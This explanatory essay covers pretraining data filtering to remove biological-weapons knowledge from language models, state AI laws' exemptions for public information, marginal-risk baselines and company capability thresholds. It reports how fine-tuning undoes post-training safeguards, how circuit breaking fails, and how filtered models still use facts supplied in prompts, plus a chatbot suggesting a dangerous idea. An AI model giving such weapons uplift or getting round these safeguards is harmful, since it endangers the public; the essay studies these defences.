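*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of filtering training data by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on the full collection and the others on versions without text related to biological weapons.

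The filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms that a language model had picked out of 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. More than 90 per cent of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept without further checks. A small classifier then judged the rest. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, about 8 per cent of the main collection. The two stages together used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training.

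The researchers tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects close to biological weapons. The answers themselves are harmless. Anyone who always picks the longest of the four options scores 46 per cent, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version of the test in which the model couldn't compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no apparent loss on tests of other subjects.

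Anyone who downloads a model can train it further, and a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo safeguards that developers added after the main training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of sensitive biology text. Another safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous subjects. It failed quickly even when the further training used harmless Wikipedia text.

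O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many. The 300 million tokens come to less than 0.1 per cent of the original training text, and each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so an attacker could train for longer. They think good training data would be harder to get than computing time. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, even though they cover fairly harmless material.

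### What a filtered model can still do

The researchers also gave the models 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. They designed the questions to be hard for non-experts who hadn't read the abstract and trivial for anyone who had. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract, so filtering had removed facts from the models but not their ability to read and use facts given in the prompt.

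Circuit breaking did better here because it interferes with dangerous material whatever its source. But no safeguard or combination of safeguards remained effective when the researchers both trained the model further and supplied the abstract.

Knowledge and reasoning are therefore partly separate sources of a model's ability. In a simplified form,

P(success) = r × [s + (1 − s)f]

where r is the chance that the model can use the facts once it has them, s is the chance that it has stored them, and f is the chance that the user or a search tool supplies them if it hasn't. Suppose r is 0.5 and filtering lowers s from 0.9 to 0.1 (all these figures are invented). For a novice with no search tool, who supplies the right facts 20 per cent of the time, filtering cuts the chance of success from 46 to 14 per cent. If a search tool supplies the facts 90 per cent of the time, it only cuts the chance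 from about 50 to 46 per cent.

Filtering helps most against someone who doesn't know what to look for. Without a search tool, a filtered model is much less likely to do what Relman's chatbot did and suggest a dangerous idea the user hadn't thought of. Filtering helps much less when an agent can search for papers itself, and it offers little protection against an expert who already has them.

In a footnote, O'Brien and colleagues take the retrieval view, arguing that a model with a search tool would probably give people little uplift because they could use the search tool themselves. This fits the part of the computer-based biology trial where everyone had received the key paper and models made no detectable difference. But most of the trial's other results suggest that people who have a search tool may still be unable to use what it finds.

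The test with abstracts also required very little reasoning, since each answer was in a single paragraph. Nobody tested whether a filtered model could combine ten papers as well as an unfiltered one. The filtered model might do worse, because background knowledge helps a reader decide which papers matter and notice when one is wrong. If so, filtering reduces a model's ability to use the papers it is given, as well as its recall. But filtering may also fail to remove some knowledge, since experiments with disguised cities have shown that models can sometimes infer a missing fact from hints in the remaining text.

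Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can produce rude text without precise knowledge, whereas a scientific fact comes from a few documents that a filter can find.

### Filtering at the AI companies

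Anthropic tried the same approach on a wider range of subjects, including chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that it reduced a model's performance on dangerous questions "by 33% relative". The score fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent on a four-option test, where guessing gives 25 per cent. The model's margin above chance therefore fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8.

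If the model guesses at random whenever it can't produce the answer, these scores mean that it could answer about 12 per cent of the questions without guessing before filtering and 8 per cent after. The test couldn't show a large effect because the unfiltered model could answer so few questions. Scores on general knowledge, prose and code did not fall significantly. Chen and colleagues left it to later work to test whether further training or information in the prompt would restore the lost ability.

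Defining what to remove was also surprisingly hard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was the best classifier on artificial examples. But when it was added as a second check on real training text, the model trained on the filtered text scored slightly higher on the dangerous questions than one trained with no filter.

Later research suggests that a more precise filter can have a much larger effect. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. With filtering, a model with 1.8 billion parameters needed 7,000 times as much computation to reach the same level in medicine. The effect grew with the size of the model. This is encouraging for developers of large models, but it doesn't show how well a model can use a medical textbook that someone puts in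 its prompt.

Anthropic has also worked on a method called GRAM, which could let developers control access to abilities with both harmful and harmless uses. The company hasn't applied GRAM to Claude or tested it on the largest models. It warns that some of these abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that neither GRAM nor filtering can separate them cleanly.

Outsiders know little about how much AI companies filter their training data. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reports that OpenAI said it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the data for an openly available model. Stella Biderman, who proposed the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, told the magazine that the companies are "incredibly secretive".

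### Legal exemptions for public information

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a very large model if it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. It excluded harm from information that was already "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from other sources (AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024).

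*My takes on SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that this exemption didn't cover everything public, though supporters often described it that way. A developer could still have been liable for harm from published information that an ordinary person couldn't reasonably have obtained. The Livermore physicists used only public sources, but an ordinary person probably couldn't have found the same papers and known which ones to read.

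The bill was more permissive about other models. The alternative source could not be a model covered by the bill (roughly, one that cost more than $100 million to train) or a version of one, but it could be a smaller model. If a chatbot that was cheaper to train gave much the same answer and ordinary people could use it, the developer of a covered model might have been able to claim the exemption.

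California enacted a different law, SB 53, in September 2025. It mainly requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk" and to report serious incidents. This risk covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. In the incident, a model must give expert-level help with a weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control.

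The California law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) excludes risks from information that is public "in a substantially similar form" from "a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is any AI model, however small, that is trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, so a developer can't claim the exemption by pointing to a competitor's chatbot.

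The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copy this exemption word for word. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, although Illinois won't require safety frameworks and audits until 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers will offer the same models everywhere.

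### When every part is public

Suppose a model combines one fact from each of twelve published papers into a dangerous procedure that none of them describes. The exemption covers the developer if each fact counts as separate "information", because every fact is public, but not if the whole procedure counts as the "information", because no other source contains it.

The second reading fits SB 53 better, because a dozen scattered facts are not in "a substantially similar form" to a finished procedure. The government made a similar argument in the *Progressive* case, that facts can become dangerous when someone combines them. But the law doesn't mention synthesis, and a developer's lawyers could reasonably argue for the first reading.

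The table applies both California texts to some other cases, going only by their wording.

| What the model does | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a web page that anyone could find | Exempt | Exempt |
| Repeats a specialist article that an ordinary person couldn't obtain | Probably not exempt | Exempt if the article counts as publicly accessible |
| Explains a public article in plain language and answers questions about it | Unclear | Unclear |
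| Combines public facts into a procedure that nobody has published | Probably not exempt | Probably not exempt |
| Gives an answer otherwise available only from a small chatbot | Possibly exempt | Not exempt |
| Carries out a cyberattack using published code | Probably not exempt | Probably not exempt |

The third case may be the most common. An explanation can contain exactly the same facts as the article and still be much more useful to a beginner. If "form" includes how easy something is to understand, the explanation falls outside the exemption. If it means only the content, the exemption covers the explanation and, with it, much of what a chatbot adds.

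In the last case, the code is public, but the risk comes from the model running it. SB 53 treats unsupervised conduct separately from expert-level assistance, and its exemption mentions only information that a model outputs. An agent's commands are technically output too, since the model writes them as text, but calling a cyberattack "information" would be a strained reading. Legislators evidently recognized that a system that acts differs from one that answers questions.

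The exemption will get harder to apply as models write more of the web. If a person asks a chatbot for a procedure and posts it on a blog, the blog is arguably a source other than a foundation model. A developer could then rely on text its own product wrote to claim the exemption. Researchers could help by dating sources and measuring how hard a combination is to assemble, as the SciHazard benchmark attempts, but none of the three laws includes a method for this.

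### The moving baseline

Laws that exempt public information apply a simple version of the marginal-risk test. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a fuller version for models that anyone can download. They recommended that researchers first identify a specific threat, then establish the existing risk and defences, and then look for evidence that open models add to the risk. They also recommended that researchers consider how easily people could defend against any new risk, and state their assumptions. They reviewed earlier studies of misuse and found that most had skipped some of these steps.

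The framework corrects the mistake of ignoring what people could already do by existing means. A report that a chatbot explained how to write a phishing email is weak evidence of added risk if criminals already had plenty of templates. But critics worry that this baseline of existing means will rise with every release.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the yearly chance of some catastrophe is 1 per cent without AI and each new model adds a quarter of a percentage point. Suppose also that regulators allow any release that adds no more than half a point.

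| Models released | Yearly chance of catastrophe | Added since the previous model | Added compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | – | – |
| 1 | 1.25% | 0.25 points | 0.25 points |
| 2 | 1.50% | 0.25 points | 0.50 points |
| 3 | 1.75% | 0.25 points | 0.75 points |
| 12 | 4.00% | 0.25 points | 3.00 points |

If regulators compare each model with the previous one, all twelve pass, even though together they quadruple the chance of catastrophe. If regulators compare each model with a world without AI, the third one fails. Comparing each model with the previous one is even more misleading when the increase in risk is measured in relative terms. The first model raises the risk by 25 per cent and the twelfth by less than 7 per cent, so the releases seem to become safer although each adds the same amount of risk.

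Companies that release similar models at the same time create a related problem. Suppose three companies each have a model that would raise the risk from 1 to 3 per cent, and releasing more than one would raise it no further. Each company can truthfully say that its release makes no difference if the others go ahead. Yet together they add two percentage points of risk, and none of them would accept responsibility for the increase.

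A fixed baseline solves this but doesn't show how much risk blocking one more model would prevent. Once eleven models are available and nobody can withdraw them, blocking the twelfth prevents only a quarter of a point of risk. A government deciding about the twelfth model should know that figure, but it should also know the total, which determines whether the whole series was acceptable.

The fixed baseline also gets harder to measure. It should describe what people could do today without AI, which differs from what they could do in 2021 because laboratory equipment and defences have changed for reasons unrelated to AI. Researchers can block chatbots during a trial, but they can't easily reproduce the conditions that would exist today if nobody had ever had them.

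SB 53 keeps the baseline partly fixed by excluding all foundation models as alternative sources, and Anthropic does the same by using the tools of 2023. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, compares help with biological and chemical weapons against the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT. But the framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. That condition brings back a moving baseline, because the increase is measured against a level of risk that already includes the competitor's model.

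### Known and novel weapons

AI companies set capability thresholds and promise stronger safeguards once a model may have crossed one. In 2025 these decisions were mostly about whether models could help beginners. Anthropic, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, strengthened its protections for Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or use such weapons. Google warned that a new version of Gemini might within months reach the company's threshold for helping novices. As a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as having "High" biological and chemical capability.

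These companies acted without proof that their models would help anyone succeed. A company that follows such a policy applies safeguards unless it can show that they aren't needed, whereas a developer claiming a legal exemption relies on the information being available elsewhere.

Anthropic now has separate thresholds for help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and help with novel ones (CB-2). In September 2026, it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

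OpenAI's 2025 framework makes a similar distinction. It rates a model "High" if the model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, and "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. A model is also Critical if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it could complete the whole process of making a known or new biological threat without human involvement. OpenAI's higher level therefore covers autonomous action as well as novelty, while the names of Anthropic's two levels refer only to novelty.

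Even the lower thresholds imply that a model is more than a library. The knowledge behind a known weapon already exists somewhere, so a model can reach CB-1 only by making that knowledge easier to find, combine or use. The higher thresholds concern results that no archive contains. The legal exemption for public information would rarely matter for these, because a novel weapon has no published source.

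The line between known and novel weapons is hard to draw in practice. A slightly altered version of a known toxin may not be on a screening program's list, but a chemist would hardly consider it a new idea. If such variants count as known, a model could help someone get past list-based safeguards without reaching the higher threshold. If they count as novel, fairly modest design software might reach it. Novel weapons aren't necessarily more harmful either, since a known disease could kill far more people than a new one that spreads poorly.

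Companies can test for CB-1 by comparing a model's answers with procedures that experts know to work, as Anthropic did when it graded biologists' plans for a published virology task. A novel weapon has no known procedure to compare against. Evaluators have to rely on experts' opinions or on harmless substitutes, such as the bacteriophage designs, because making a dangerous design to test it would create the danger.
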